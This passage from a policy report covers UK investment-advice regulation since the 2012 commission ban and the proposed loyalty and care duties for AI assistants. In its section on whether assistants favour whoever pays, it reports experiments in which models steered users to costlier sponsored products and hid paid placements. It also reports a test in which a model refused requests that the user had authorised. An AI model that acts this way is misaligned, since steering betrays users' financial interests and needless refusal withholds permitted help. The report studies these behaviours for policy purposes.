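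People may not use good advice even when it is free. Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2012) studied a large German brokerage that offered unbiased advice to about 8,000 customers. Few accepted, and those who did tended not to follow it. The customers who needed the advice most were the least likely to accept it. Improving what people get by default may therefore help more of them than making good advice cheaper.

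A wealthy British client usually ends up with the second option, and she gains from the ban if commissions had been biasing her adviser's recommendations. An employee in a workplace pension falls back on a default that is probably better than a conflicted adviser's choice. The same comparison would apply to a rule against sponsored recommendations by AI assistants, where the third option might be a search engine or a friend.

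The saver with £15,000 in cash has the strongest case that the ban left her worse off. If a bank adviser in 2010 would have persuaded her to buy an ordinary share fund and keep it, she was probably better off with him, even after commission. But she may have been better off in cash if he would have sold her an investment bond and then moved her to another one four years later.

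## What has the UK done about unmet demand for advice, and did it work?

Since 2015 the government and the FCA have tried several ways to get help to people like the saver with £15,000 while keeping the ban on commission for investment advice. Changing the legal definition of advice made little difference. Cheap automated advice mostly reached people who could have had an adviser anyway. A free service called targeted support, which began in April 2026, looks more promising because well-known firms have joined it. However, the figures published so far cover only the number of firms, not the number of customers they have helped.

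### The Financial Advice Market Review

The Treasury and the FCA launched the Financial Advice Market Review in August 2015, less than three years after the ban. According to the FCA's *Financial Advice Market Review (FAMR)*, they wanted to make advice cheaper and easier to get, and to calm firms' fears of future claims "without watering down levels of consumer protection". After 268 responses and a survey of 233 firms, they published 28 recommendations in March 2016. The FCA reported that the bodies responsible had carried out all of them by 2020.

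In the main legal change, the Treasury narrowed the definition of regulated advice for authorised firms to personal recommendations. Previously, such a firm could be giving regulated advice by commenting on whether a particular fund was worth buying, even if it knew nothing about the customer. After the change, the FCA published guidance on what counts as a personal recommendation.

Some firms still told the FCA in 2019 and 2020 that they held back helpful guidance for fear that it would count as advice. In April 2020, just after share prices fell sharply, the FCA issued guidance on what firms could tell worried customers without making a personal recommendation. In its evaluation that year, the FCA mentioned only one firm that had begun prompting customers to act on their finances.

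The change in the law probably did little because it let firms give a kind of help that people already had. Authorised firms could now say more about products in general, but people wanted help applying the information to themselves. Depending on the source of guidance, 55% to 67% of users said it had helped them "a little" to make a decision, and only 14% to 34% said "a lot". In interviews, people said guidance explained the basics but did not make them confident enough to open, for example, a stocks and shares ISA. A firm would have had to discuss their circumstances to give them that confidence, and that would have turned the guidance into a personal recommendation.

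### Automated advice

Automated advice, often called robo-advice, was the main way the review proposed to cut costs. A customer answers questions online about her goals, when she will need the money and how she would feel about losing some of it. An algorithm then recommends one of a few ready-made portfolios. In May 2016 the FCA set up an Advice Unit to give firms feedback on how its rules applied to the services they were building. By 2020 the unit had received 137 applications and accepted 65.

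Automated advice cost about 0.8% a year, including investment charges, compared with 1.9% for a human adviser, whose clients also paid an initial charge averaging 2.4%. Over ten years, on a balance that stays at £15,000, the automated service would cost £1,200 and the human adviser £3,210.

Few people used the automated services. The money invested through them grew from £0.4 billion in 2016 to £3.2 billion in 2019, but that was less than 0.5% of the retail investment market. Only 1.3% of adults had used one in the year before the FCA's 2020 survey. The typical user was confident, aged between 25 and 44, and had more than £10,000 to invest. Many firms had told the FCA that they were aiming at first-time investors with small sums. They attracted some people who had only ever held cash and wanted to experiment, but the other main group of users already invested online and wanted something cheaper.

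Lack of awareness explains much of the low use, since only 19% of adults had heard of automated advice. But even among those who had, only about one in fifteen used it in a year. The FCA's interviews suggest why the rest stayed away:

- Most people wanted to speak to somebody, especially when opening the account, to be sure they were not making a mistake. This was most common among people over 40, who were starting to face decisions about pensions.
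- Many disliked the idea of an algorithm making the recommendation instead of a professional who would consider their circumstances.
- They did not recognise the companies. They worried about scams, weak security and firms that might not survive.

These interviews took place before most people had used an AI assistant, so the distrust of algorithms may have weakened since. The wish for reassurance before committing £15,000 has less to do with technology, so it may have changed less.

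Firms also struggled to make money from small accounts. Users often put in about £500 to try a service, and a 0.8% charge on that is £4 a year. If the £3.2 billion belonged to the 1.3% of adults who used these services, the average customer had roughly £4,700 and paid less than £40 a year, including the cost of the investments. Some firms were still making losses in 2020 and relied on outside investors.

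Several services did not last. The Swiss bank UBS decided in 2018 to close its British service, SmartWealth, and the bank Investec closed Click & Invest the following year. JPMorgan Chase bought Nutmeg, one of the best-known independent services, in 2021. Wealthsimple, a Canadian company, then left the UK and passed its customers to a rival, Moneyfarm. Large companies had the money to wait for customers, but their size did not guarantee that they would find them.

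Use of automated advice still grew. About 800,000 people used it by 2024. As a share of adults, that was roughly twice the 2020 level, by the FCA's later and probably narrower count. This growth could account for more than half of the rise in the number of people taking any regulated advice, although some of these users probably saw a human adviser too.

In 2020, 32% of people with at least £20,000 to invest said they would take digital advice. Four years later, most of them had not done so.

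### Why firms did not sell one-off advice

Advice from a human on a single question would have given people an option between a website and a full review of their finances. Most firms decided not to offer it, because taking on a client cost about the same however narrow the question, and they already had enough wealthy clients.

Advisers also had a financial reason to prefer ongoing advice to one-off advice. A client who invests £150,000 pays £3,600 at the start, at the average rate of 2.4%. If she then pays 0.8% a year for ongoing advice and stays for ten years, as firms expected most clients to do, the firm earns another £12,000. A firm that sells her only one-off advice gives up that £12,000, about three quarters of the total. Where firms offered both services, more than 90% of new customers went into ongoing advice, and its share of firms' revenue rose from 60% in 2016 to 70% in 2019.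 The FCA was concerned that some of those customers were paying for ongoing advice they did not need.

Firms also faced legal risk from the questions they left out. Suppose an adviser doesn't ask the saver about debts and tells her to put her £15,000 into an ISA that holds shares, when she owes £6,000 on a credit card at 25% interest. The debt costs her £1,500 a year, far more than the ISA is likely to earn on the same £6,000, so she has a good case for compensation. The safest course is to ask about everything, but then the simple service costs as much as the full one. The rules gave advisers some reason for this caution, since advisers had to consider the "necessary" information about a client. According to FIN's *FCA consults on simplified advice*, the FCA proposed that advisers ask only for "sufficient" information when the advice is simpler.

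### Targeted support

In December 2023, as part of their Advice Guidance Boundary Review, the FCA and the Treasury began consulting on targeted support, a new category between guidance and advice. The FCA's board approved the final rules on 26 February 2026, firms could apply from 2 March, and the service began on 6 April. The FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) estimates that the markets for advice and guidance leave 23 million people underserved. This is a looser measure of the advice gap than the 15.8 million in the FCA's 2024 survey, which includes only unadvised people with £10,000 or more in savings or in a pension they will soon use.

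A firm first defines a group of customers with something in common, such as holding a lot of cash for a long time. It then works out a suggestion that should leave people in that group better off, and offers it to customers who fit the description. It can suggest a product or a change to something they already have, such as paying more into a pension.

#### Which duties apply

The firm does not have to assess whether the suggestion suits each individual, which is the expensive part of advice. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA Near-Final Rules On New Targeted Support For Pensions*, the firm must still follow the Consumer Duty, the FCA's general requirement that firms act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. It must also follow product governance rules, which require firms to identify the people a product is meant for and check that it reaches them. Only authorised firms may offer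 targeted support, and the Financial Ombudsman Service can hear complaints about it.

A client might need her £15,000 for a deposit on a flat next spring. An adviser has to ask when she will need the money. Under targeted support, she is protected only if the firm excluded people who will soon spend their savings from the group and asked enough questions to identify them. Some customers will therefore get suggestions that an adviser would not have made. The FCA has accepted this risk because most of them would otherwise have had no help.

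#### Who pays

Targeted support is usually free, so the firm has to cover its costs from elsewhere in its business, most obviously from charges on the products it suggests. It can do this because targeted support is mostly outside the adviser charging rules, including the commission ban. In 2012, the FSA stopped product companies from funding advice this way by making them charge separately for it.

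Many of the firms that have joined sell their own products, so they can profit from a suggestion without receiving commission from another company. If a firm suggests its own fund at 0.9% a year when a similar one costs 0.2%, a customer with £15,000 pays an extra £105 a year. The Consumer Duty requires products to offer fair value, which should rule out the worst cases, but it does not require a firm to suggest the cheapest fund on the market. The customer may still do better than she would by holding cash. If shares beat cash by four percentage points a year on average, she earns an extra £600 a year before charges, and the more expensive fund charges her £135.

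#### Who has joined

| 2026 | Firms |
|---|---|
| January | 19 using the FCA's free pre-application service |
| 26 March | 7 had applied for permission |
| Summer | 13 had applied, 7 had permission, none refused |
| 2 December | 19 had permission |
| FCA's estimate of the eventual number | About 96 |

After eight months, a fifth of the expected firms had permission to offer targeted support. The January figure is from *'Slow start' expected for targeted support as rules go live* (Panayi, 2026). Panayi's *FCA reveals 13 firms applied for targeted support authorisation* gives the March and summer counts and the FCA's estimate, and the December count is from Wraight.

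Targeted support could reach more people than the number of firms suggests, because some of them have millions of customers. The first seven were Royal London, Vanguard, Quilter, Legal & General, Zopa Bank, Monzo and Aviva. Professional Adviser's *Barclays receives targeted support authorisation* (2026) reported that Barclays got permission in September and planned a "carefully controlled rollout". NatWest and Santander were preparing to offer it too, according to Professional Adviser's *Natwest and Santander latest banks planning to offer targeted support* (2026). Barclays stopped giving advice in its branches in 2011, so targeted support is bringing back some of the institutions whose departure accounted for most of the fall in adviser numbers.

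Professional Adviser's *Plum approved for targeted support as it eyes advice market* (2026) reports that Plum, a money app, plans to deliver its suggestions through AI. Unlike a general-purpose assistant, Plum has FCA permission and owes its customers the duties that come with it.

A firm with permission to offer targeted support may not yet have made any suggestions to customers. Aviva planned to introduce its service in phases from the summer, and in August the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown was still preparing to use targeted support for the first time. The FCA has said that targeted support will help millions of people. To see whether it does, the regulator will need to know how many customers got a suggestion, how many followed it, and what they would have done otherwise.

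### Limited scope advice

Targeted support cannot give a customer a personalised recommendation, so the FCA has returned to one-off advice for that purpose. Its 2023 discussion paper suggested a separate set of rules for "simplified advice", but by June 2025 the FCA had decided to amend the existing rules instead, according to Nazir's *FCA scraps standalone simplified advice regime*. It consulted in March 2026 and published the final rules on 2 December. After feedback from advisers, it renamed the service "limited scope advice".

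The FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice* explains how the rules will work in practice from June 2027. Advisers will need to consider only the information relevant to the decision at hand, and can assess a client's attitude to risk without a long questionnaire. They may not need to test the client's knowledge of a product designed for beginners. Their written report can be short and refer to risk warnings the client has already received. Each of these should save the adviser time, which makes up most of the cost of advice.

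Firms would have to cut their costs sharply to serve the smallest savers without losing money. A client with £15,000 pays £360 at the average initial charge, so a firm that spends £1,000 taking her on would have to cut that cost by almost two thirds to break even. The FCA has kept the rules that the adviser must hold the full Level 4 qualification and agree a fee with the client. Before 2012, banks asked for a lower qualification for simplified advice, and the regulator refused.

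Professional Adviser's *FCA launches limited scope advice framework* (2026) reports that the FCA expects the framework to reach more than 200,000 people, including some who would get a cheaper form of ongoing advice. That is only about one in eighty of the 15.8 million unadvised adults who may need support, or one in eleven of the 2.2 million who gave a reason related to fees.

Ongoing advice may become cheaper to provide without becoming cheaper for clients. The old rules required firms to check every year that a client's investments still suited her, but firms will be able to decide how often to do this. A client with £25,000 who pays 0.8% a year could get a review every three years and still pay £200 a year. Advisers rarely compete on price, so some firms will probably keep the savings.

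Firms and consumer groups broadly supported the proposals. The consumer organisation Which? (2026) welcomed the aim of offering different kinds of support at a cost people can afford. According to Professional Adviser's *Clearer simplified advice guidance needed to 'drive genuine progress'*, PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and advisers, also welcomed the ambition but wanted clearer guidance on how much information is "sufficient" to judge whether advice is suitable.

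PIMFA's worry is about the saver with the credit card. Her debts are surely relevant to whether she should invest, but it is less clear whether her partner's pension is. The Ombudsman has said it will generally not treat a narrow service as unfair if the firm explained its limits clearly and followed the FCA's rules. That should reassure firms, but the Ombudsman will still decide each complaint on its own facts. The FCA has promised case studies, and firms may wait for them before launching anything.

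### Price, trust, awareness and legal risk

Automated advice is the closest the UK has come to testing how price affects demand for advice. It cut the cost by more than half but also removed the human adviser, so it didn't test price alone. The FCA's interviews suggest that many people wanted a human adviser, whose time makes advice expensive. Some firms responded by adding human support to their apps, and the FCA expected these mixed services to dominate.

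Two studies from abroad suggest that price matters a good deal to people who are already thinking about advice, and much less to those who are not. A visible fee put off many people in Kramer's Dutch experiment, but few customers of the German brokerage accepted free advice.

| | Price to the customer | Familiar company | Contact with a person | Who makes the first move | Legal risk to the firm |
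|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full advice | High | Sometimes | Yes | Usually the customer | High for each client |
| Automated advice | Low | Rarely, at first | Little or none | The customer | One error can affect many customers |
| Targeted support | Usually none | Usually | Varies | Often the firm | Lower, with no individual assessment |
| Limited scope advice | Probably lower than full advice | Sometimes | Usually | Usually the customer | Lower, but still decided case by case |

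Who makes first contact may matter as much as price. Bank staff used to prompt their customers, while people had to find automated services themselves. Targeted support lets a firm approach its own customers again. The government also plans to let workplace pension providers send suggestions to members who have not opted out of direct marketing. This would reach people who have never thought of looking for advice, if they already have an account with a participating firm. It also brings back the old danger that a firm will contact people in order to sell them something.

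The evidence on legal risk comes mostly from firms, which have an interest in lighter liability, and few clients complain to the Ombudsman. But firms have also acted on the concern. For years they declined to sell simple advice that carried the full duty to assess each client. Within eight months of the FCA dropping that duty for targeted support, 19 firms had permission to offer it. The FCA also dropped the requirement to charge a separate fee, so the change in legal risk doesn't fully explain the uptake.

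The new service removes most of the obstacles that held automated advice back. A Barclays customer with £15,000 in cash could soon get a suggestion from her own bank without having to look for help or pay for it. If most customers like her ignore these suggestions, lack of interest was probably a bigger barrier than the price of advice. If they follow them, the FCA will have to check what they bought.

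## What duties are proposed for AI assistants, and what do providers owe now?

The saver with £15,000 can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service if a bank carelessly suggests an investment ISA to her under targeted support. She cannot if a general-purpose AI assistant makes the same suggestion, and the provider's terms probably leave any loss with her. Lawyers, researchers and a US senator have proposed duties that would change this. Most of the proposals would still let a provider earn money from the companies whose products it recommends. The UK has banned investment advisers from doing this since the end of 2012.

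### What the terms of service promise

Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, compared the consumer terms of four leading AI assistants (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok) in force in April 2026, and sorted them by how far each provider accepted responsibility towards its users. The Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative, which studies how AI agents could serve their users' interests, commissioned the work.

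| Position a provider can take | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Expressly denies acting as the customer's agent | OpenAI and xAI, in contracts with businesses |
| Does not deny it, but puts the risk of relying on answers on the user | All four assistants, in consumer terms |
| Leaves the question open | None of the four |
| Accepts defined duties, such as loyalty or care | None of the four |

In law, an agent is someone who acts on another person's behalf and normally owes them loyalty. None of the four providers expressly tells consumers that it is not their agent, but their terms have much the same effect. Users are responsible for what they do with an answer, the service comes without a warranty, and the provider limits what it will pay if something goes wrong. Google tells users, in capitals, not to rely on its services for "medical, legal, financial, or other professional advice".

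The limits on what providers must pay are small. The project's website, Loyal Agents, lists Google's as $200 or a year's fees, whichever is more, and xAI's as $100 or the fees paid. If the saver followed Grok's suggestion, put everything into shares and lost £3,000, xAI's terms would limit her claim to $360, even after a year of paying about $30 a month. A British court could refuse to enforce a limit that it judged unfair, but she would have to go to court to find out whether it would.

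Greenwood found that paying for a subscription generally gives users more access and capacity without changing their legal protection. The debate about pricing people out therefore starts from a position where subscribers and free users have the same weak protection, and neither can buy a loyal version of any of these four products.

Companies that sell software to law firms often do accept such duties. A client's communications with a lawyer can lose their legal privilege if an outsider sees them, but a US court held in 1961 that the privilege can cover a non-lawyer who acts as the lawyer's agent. Software companies agree to act only on the firm's instructions and to keep its data confidential, because lawyers could not safely use their products otherwise. An ordinary user has no such arrangement. In 2026 a federal court in New York held that privilege did not cover material that a criminal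 defendant had produced with the public version of Claude on his own initiative.

Greenwood concludes that providers have chosen their position and could choose another. He suggests selling the stronger terms to any customer "at a market-appropriate price". Customers who paid extra would then be owed loyalty, while everyone else would keep their current terms.

### What the law adds

The UK's FCA says that people who use general-purpose assistants are not receiving regulated advice. However, International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports that a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within the FCA's remit. A saver's rights therefore depend on which kind of tool she uses, even if both would give her the same answer.

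| Who suggests the ISA | Main duties to her | If the suggestion was careless |
|---|---|---|
| Financial adviser | Suitable advice in her interests, no commission | Ombudsman |
| Bank offering targeted support | A suggestion that should benefit people like her; Consumer Duty | Ombudsman |
| AI tool built to give financial advice | Probably an adviser's duties | Ombudsman, if the provider is authorised |
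| General-purpose AI assistant | Terms of service and general law | A claim against the provider, which its terms try to limit |

The solicitor Fatchett and his colleagues tested the FCA's position by asking several widely available assistants for specific financial advice. Their challenge is somewhat persuasive, because the FCA's "reasonable observer" test for a personal recommendation depends on what the customer hears, and the company's purpose in building the software is at most part of the context. Providers of general-purpose assistants also lack authorisation, so the wider legal definition of advice applies to them.

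The FCA's position is easier to defend on another legal condition, that a company must be giving advice "by way of business". A provider runs a business, but if its assistant answers questions about recipes and homework as well as funds, a court might not accept that the provider is in the business of advising on investments.

That defence weakens as general-purpose assistants add financial features. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, and promised personalised financial guidance based on users' income, debts and spending. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) cites this as a reason to regulate AI agents more strictly. A British version would look much like a tool built for financial advice. In September, members of the House of Lords pressed the FCA on whether platforms such as ChatGPT belong inside its regulatory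 perimeter, according to *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* (Hughes, 2026).

American providers have few specific duties either. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI agents, and that Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices. So far it has mostly punished companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, such as DoNotPay, which sold an "AI lawyer". Many states also let customers undo a mistaken automated purchase if the software gave them no chance to catch the error, and providers cannot remove that right in their terms.

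### The Mills Review and the FCA's reply

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, a senior official about to leave the regulator, to review how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, published in July, Mills (2026) concluded that the existing framework was sound and advised against rushing to write new rules. But he was uneasy about the regulatory perimeter, and his first recommendation was that the FCA review, within three to six months, the use of general-purpose assistants outside it.

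Mills wanted that review to cover savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. It would examine how the line between advice and guidance works in a conversation, the business test, and the rules on financial promotions, which restrict who can invite the public to invest. The FCA would then choose between changing its guidance, asking the government to change the regulatory perimeter, and leaving things as they are. For the longer term, he suggested the FCA ask for stronger powers over specific activities, so it could act against a harmful practice without making every provider apply for authorisation.

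Mills's reason for hurrying was that providers could come to rely on subscriptions, referral arrangements, paid placement or "preferential routing", which means sending users to favoured companies. He warned that a service much like a regulated one could then become established outside the regulatory perimeter before oversight caught up. This would bring back third-party income for investment recommendations, more than a decade after the UK banned it for advisers.

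He also pointed out that targeted support is aimed at groups, while an assistant can draw on one person's prompts and data. Assistants currently carry lighter duties than targeted support, even though they are the more personal service.

The FCA replied on 19 October with *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, a speech by its chief data, information and intelligence officer (Rusu, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the regulator is building six of the seven recommendations into its current work. EconoTimes does not identify the seventh. Rusu also promised a framework, to be developed with other regulators and AI companies, for agents that act on a customer's behalf. It would cover how to identify an agent, what authority it has and who is accountable for it. The FCA set no deadline.

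So far, the FCA has only asked providers of general-purpose assistants for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" about the limits of what their models produce (Rusu, quoted in Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). Three days after Rusu's request, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate a change in the law on AI (Professional Adviser, 2026, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*).

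Disclaimers would correct a real misunderstanding. In July the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who invested or were considering it. It found that 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% thought they could get compensation if it misled them. Mills found similar confusion in a larger survey. Yet 73% of the FCA's respondents knew that AI can be inaccurate, so the familiar warning about mistakes seems to have reached most of them. Many still seem unaware that they would bear the loss.

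But a disclaimer gives the saver no new rights, and a disclaimer about an answer's limits would not tell her whether a fund company had paid for the answer. The FCA's caution is reasonable if there is little evidence of harm so far, and Mills himself wanted evidence to trigger intervention. The regulator was similarly cautious in 2012 about commission on sales without advice, but that commission was already common. Providers of AI assistants are only starting to take advertising and referral income, and a rule is easier to introduce before they depend on the money.

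### Do assistants favour whoever pays?

Researchers at the University of Washington and Princeton tested how the language models behind AI assistants respond when their company has a commercial interest in the answer. In some tests, the sponsored product was identical to a rival but cost more. Owens and Law report that in most cases the models steered users to the more expensive sponsored product, even at double the price. The models also failed to disclose paid placements and recommended sponsored payday loans.

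Testing identical products is a good design because it rules out better quality as a reason for recommending the more expensive one. An American broker who recommended an expensive annuity could always claim that it had better features, but here the user gained nothing for the extra money. If a model steered the saver to a fund charging 0.4% a year instead of an identical one charging 0.2%, she would pay £60 a year on her £15,000 rather than £30.

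The experiment shows what a model does when a provider gives it a reason to favour a sponsor. It is weaker evidence about the assistants people use now, because a provider can keep advertisements separate from answers. Owens and Law also work for a group that campaigns for stricter rules, and their summary leaves out how widely the results varied between models.

They also cite Walmart, whose chief executive told investors that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who did not. Shoppers planning a large order may be more likely to ask for help, so the assistant probably caused only part of the difference.

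Most users would struggle to notice a biased answer. The saver sees the funds the assistant names but not the ones it passed over. If the assistant doesn't mention the sponsorship, she would have to research the market herself to find the bias, which is the work she wanted to avoid. Clients of human advisers can also miss the incentives behind the advice. Few of the broker clients in the Oregon retirement plan understood what their advisers earned from them.

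A provider can also instruct a model to be loyal. Greenwood gave GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, a written contract setting out its duties to the user and ran it through 47 invented situations. An automated check tested whether payments from sellers had influenced the model's decisions. The model passed every time, but only three situations raised the issue. For the 40 consumer situations, a second AI model judged whether each response as a whole met the standard expected of a fiduciary, and it passed 33.

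Greenwood describes one kind of failure in which the model declined requests that the user had authorised, citing unjustified doubts about its authority. Strict duties may therefore protect users from bad help by leading assistants to help them less.

The two experiments suggest that a model's loyalty depends heavily on its provider's instructions. If so, a rule covering the provider's contracts and instructions could change the advice users get. Such a rule is harder to apply to a human adviser who sincerely believes in expensive funds.

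### The proposals compared

The table orders the main proposals from the weakest to the strictest, with the British commission ban for comparison.

| Proposal | Who would owe the duty, and when | Third-party income |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers requested by the FCA | Providers of general-purpose assistants, on financial answers | Unaffected |
| Voluntary contract (Greenwood) | Any provider that chooses to offer one | Allowed if disclosed |
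| Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act | Providers of AI agents | Allowed unless the agent's side gains at the user's expense |
| Stanford brief (Genasci Smith and colleagues) | Companies that develop or run agents, for tasks that users delegate | Allowed if disclosed and not a cause of harmful steering |
| Fiduciary duty arising from conduct (Marks) | Companies whose assistants take on a trusted role | Kickbacks banned |
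| UK commission ban | Firms that recommend a retail investment to an individual | Banned, even if disclosed |

#### Promises in a contract

Under Greenwood's scheme, a provider would promise in its contract with the user to stay within limits the user sets, such as how much an agent may spend and which sellers it may use. It would also promise not to let a seller's payment influence a recommendation without the user's knowledge. A company that builds a service on another company's model could make these promises even if the model's developer does not.

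*Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, from the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, places this kind of arrangement between two extremes. The provider could be a fiduciary who must put the user first, or it could only supply a tool and leave the user with all the risk. Consumer Reports wants independent audits of agents, because a company could promise loyalty and still build a product that favours its partners. Greenwood notes that the organisation's own website terms deny any fiduciary relationship with its users.

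A voluntary contract can protect only the users of providers that offer one. Such a contract would not have worked well in the British market before the ban, where clients had little reason to look for an adviser who refused commission.

#### Senator Warner's draft

In June 2026 Mark Warner, a US senator, published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act. Companies that provide AI agents would register with the FTC, which would keep a list of trusted providers that met basic privacy and security standards. The draft would also forbid an agent from benefiting its own side "to the detriment of the user".

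A commission would be legal under that wording unless it made the user worse off. Genasci Smith and colleagues support the idea of a registry, but they point out that the draft would not require registered providers to use the identity and authority checks that a US standards agency would develop for banks and shops.

#### The Stanford brief

The brief by Genasci Smith and colleagues for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI proposes the most detailed set of duties, with at least four obligations. The companies that develop and run agents would owe these duties, because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages.

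**A duty to disclose commercial ties** would require a company to reveal any referral fee, affiliate deal or revenue-sharing arrangement that could influence the agent's decisions. It would regulate only third-party income, and it would probably not do much alone, since many British clients thought advice was free even when firms disclosed their commission. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that disclosure is inadequate when users lack the time or skill to judge it. Users of an agent may also never see the options it rejected.

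**Do not steer users harmfully.** This duty would bar an agent from directing its user to the company's products, or a partner's, in a way that materially undermines her interests. The brief's example of a risk is Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from other websites as well as Amazon's. Amazon collects data on every purchase and could favour its advertisers.

This obligation also falls short of a ban. An agent that took £450 to pick a fund costing the saver an extra £150 a year would surely breach it. But if the fund charges 0.25% a year when an identical one charges 0.2%, and the provider earns £20 from the choice, the saver loses £7.50 a year. The provider could argue that this does not materially undermine the saver's interests. Under the British rule, an adviser could not take the £20. That rule is easier to enforce, because a regulator has to find only the payment, not prove harm.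 But it also cuts off income that might pay for free help at little cost to the user.

**Use data only for the task.** Companies could use the information an agent obtains only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to other uses, such as advertising, training new models or selling the data. The commission ban had no equivalent, because it dealt with the income British advisers earned from selling products. For an assistant that earns money from targeted advertisements, this duty could matter more than the rules on referral fees. If many users refuse consent, the provider loses part of the income that pays for its free tier.

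Under one proposed duty, an agent would need the user's explicit approval before high-stakes acts in sensitive areas such as finance. Genasci Smith and colleagues do not want this for every action, because an agent that constantly asks permission would barely function as an agent. The rule mostly guards against mistakes that are hard to reverse, so it is closer to a duty of care, and it does not affect third-party income. It resembles the British requirement that a client agree to the adviser's charge before paying it.

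These duties would apply only when an agent acts with delegated authority, and only within the task the user delegated. Genasci Smith and colleagues model this limit on a US pensions law that makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. The duties would start in sectors that already have fiduciary duties, such as health and finance.

The limit leaves out the saver's original question. The provider owes her loyalty if she asks its assistant to open an ISA and move the money, but not if the assistant names a fund and she buys it herself, even if the fund company paid for the mention. The British ban applies from the moment of recommendation because a commission can already do harm at that point, and the experiments on sponsored products also concern recommendations. Still, a duty that covered every conversation would apply to those about recipes and homework,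 and the narrow version may have a better chance of becoming law.

Users would also find it hard to enforce the duties themselves. If a biased recommendation costs each of a million savers £7.50 a year, they lose £7.5 million in total, but hardly any would notice and none would sue over £7.50. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want government enforcement alongside private claims, and would require companies to report serious incidents to the FTC.

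#### Duties that an assistant creates by its conduct

Owens and Law would hold AI agents to the same standards as human agents. An agent booking a holiday would have to find the cheapest flight that fits the user's criteria, regardless of what an airline had offered its developer. They expect companies to object that their models are too complex for anyone to guarantee their loyalty, and reply that this, if true, is an argument against releasing the agents.

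Marks explains when such a duty should arise. Earlier scholars proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries" with duties to their users, but the idea never took hold in law. Marks thinks it failed because people do not give a platform a defined job or trust it as a patient trusts a doctor. AI assistants are different, because companies market them as advisers, therapists and companions. Users can also develop that kind of trust in an assistant through conversation alone.

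Suppose the saver has discussed her debts with an assistant for months, and it tells her that it knows her finances and will look after her interests. On Marks's view, a court should consider how the company marketed and designed the assistant, how the assistant presented itself, and how far she relied on it. If a duty arose, it would bind the company that offered her the assistant and would apply to the role the assistant had taken on. The company could not remove the duty through standard terms of service, so the disclaimers Greenwood found would offer little protection.

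Marks's proposal comes closest to the British ban, because its duty of loyalty would rule out kickbacks and self-dealing. It might still be looser, because fiduciary law often lets a client consent to a conflict of interest after full disclosure, whereas a British investment adviser cannot take commission even if the client agrees. Ordinary advertisements beside an answer might also be allowed.

Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that existing law can impose this duty. Agency law would require users to control the agent's actions directly, and users of AI agents mostly do not, so they want Congress to create the duty. Marks relies on a broader tradition in which courts find fiduciary relationships case by case, and concludes that judges could start imposing the duty now.

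Case-by-case duties could protect people who ask an AI assistant a question as well as those who have it buy something for them. But a provider could not be sure in advance which conversations would create a duty. British firms faced a milder version of this uncertainty over what counted as regulated advice, and some responded by telling their customers less.

Some researchers would apply a fiduciary standard to conversational assistants in general, because people confide in them about money and mental health much as they would in a professional. The required care would rise with an assistant's capabilities and its access to private information. The proposal mainly concerns care and designing for the user's best interests, so its effect on income from third parties would depend on how a court or legislature applied it.

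## How would the cost of these duties fall on an AI assistant?

A duty of loyalty would reduce the income that the provider of a free assistant gets from advertisers and sellers, and a duty of care would add to its expenses. A rule against steering would probably leave free tiers in place, but a ban on all third-party income could shrink or close them, depending on how cheaply providers can answer questions and how long investors will cover the losses.

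### How providers pay for assistants

Most people who use an AI assistant pay nothing for it. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about one in twelve of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users now pays. That count includes accounts bought by employers, so the share of private individuals who pay is lower. In February, OpenAI had just over 50 million consumer subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in eighteen.

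OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT that same month. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says they help fund the free tier, alongside income from subscriptions, business customers and developers. By the end of August, their revenue was running at $1 billion a year. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief put the pace at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year. The $2 billion figure is the safer guide to an ordinary month, and is about 6% of the $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI expects for 2026.

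Referral and checkout fees are closer to the old commission, because the provider earns them when a user buys. They are still small. AI checkouts made up less than 1% of Black Friday payments, according to a Korean news report, *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* (송, 2026). But Meta plans to fund Muse, its free agent, by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). OpenAI has so far kept its agent, Dots, for paying customers. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists consumer and business plans that include Dots, but not the free tier.

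### What a free user costs to serve

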